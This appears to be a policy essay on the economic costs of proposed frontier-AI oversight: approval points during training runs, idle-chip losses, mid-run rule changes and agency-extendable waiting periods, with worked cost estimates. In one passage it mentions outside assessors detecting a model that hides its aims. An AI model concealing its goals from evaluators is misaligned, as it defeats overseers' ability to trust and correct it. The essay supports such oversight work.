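Amodei also wants an agency to have the power to block training when a model would be too capable for the safeguards around it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made a related proposal that developers agree not to cross certain limits until researchers can better understand and monitor AI systems. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

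Anyone who forecasts the cost of such a system now is in the same position as the SEC in 2003, because the responsible agency would write the standard after the law passed and then revise it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for private auditors of AI companies, recommends that auditors and others update standards as they learn from real outcomes. This is sensible in such a fast-changing field, but each update can make an earlier cost estimate useless. Legislators could require a new estimate whenever the standard changes substantially.

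Waiting would probably cost more than the reviews. Suppose a developer needs approval at six points during a run on 100,000 chips, and each decision takes 10 days instead of the expected 3. At the depreciation of $2.4 million a day used for the training pauses, the result is:

| Time per decision | Total wait | Loss if all chips stand idle | Loss if 80% do other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 18 days | $43 million | $9 million |
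| 10 days | 60 days | $144 million | $29 million |

A deadline for each decision would limit this cost. A missed deadline should not lead to automatic approval, because an overworked agency would then approve the runs it understood least. Instead, the agency could be required to explain the delay in writing and let training continue on a smaller scale until it decided. Fewer approval points would also help, provided they came before the stages at which a model was likely to gain dangerous abilities.

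Rule changes during a training run could be even more expensive. A developer that had to restart because of a new rule would lose the computing it had already used, as OpenAI did when it abandoned its run after the September incident. A law could prevent this by holding each run to the requirements in force when it began. It would need an exception for serious dangers discovered later, but a broad exception would give developers little certainty, so it would have to be narrow.

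*We need 3rd party training run assessments* offers another way to save money. Detecting a model that hides its aims takes different skills from building one, so one outside organisation could employ specialists in detection and work for several developers. Developers would then not each have to pay for their own team. They would sometimes have to wait for the shared assessors, but idle chips cost millions of dollars a day, so keeping a few spare assessors to shorten the wait would be much cheaper.

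### Waiting periods that an agency can extend

Amodei proposes that developers wait before using a new model for research. The wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, but the agency could lengthen it substantially, so a cost forecast based on 60 days would cover only the minimum wait.

If there is a 30 percent chance that the agency extends the wait from the 60-day minimum to 180 days, the expected wait is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 180 = 96 days, 60 percent longer than the minimum. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, the expected loss of progress rises from 10 days to 16.

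This still understates the loss, because the agency would be most likely to extend the wait for the models that speed up research the most. If it extends the wait only for models that would double the speed of research, delaying one of those models loses 90 days of progress, and delaying any other model loses 10. The expected loss is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 34 days, more than three times the simple forecast. Part of the extra loss is deliberate, since the wait is meant for these models.

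Legislators can limit the uncertainty and still allow extensions. They could set a maximum total wait, require the agency to name the safety problem that justifies each extension, and end the wait once the developer has solved that problem. With a maximum, however, the developer could proceed even if the problem were unsolved. To address this, Congress could let the agency exceed the maximum, but only through a separate decision that a court can review.

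For all these duties, someone has to record the burdens that don't appear on an invoice. Developers could log how long they wait for each decision, how many chips sit idle while they wait, and how much time staff spend answering evaluators' questions. They should start keeping these records before the duties take effect. Dias and colleagues had to infer the cost of the microbe rules from papers and grants years later, and could not tell how much of the increase the rules had caused.
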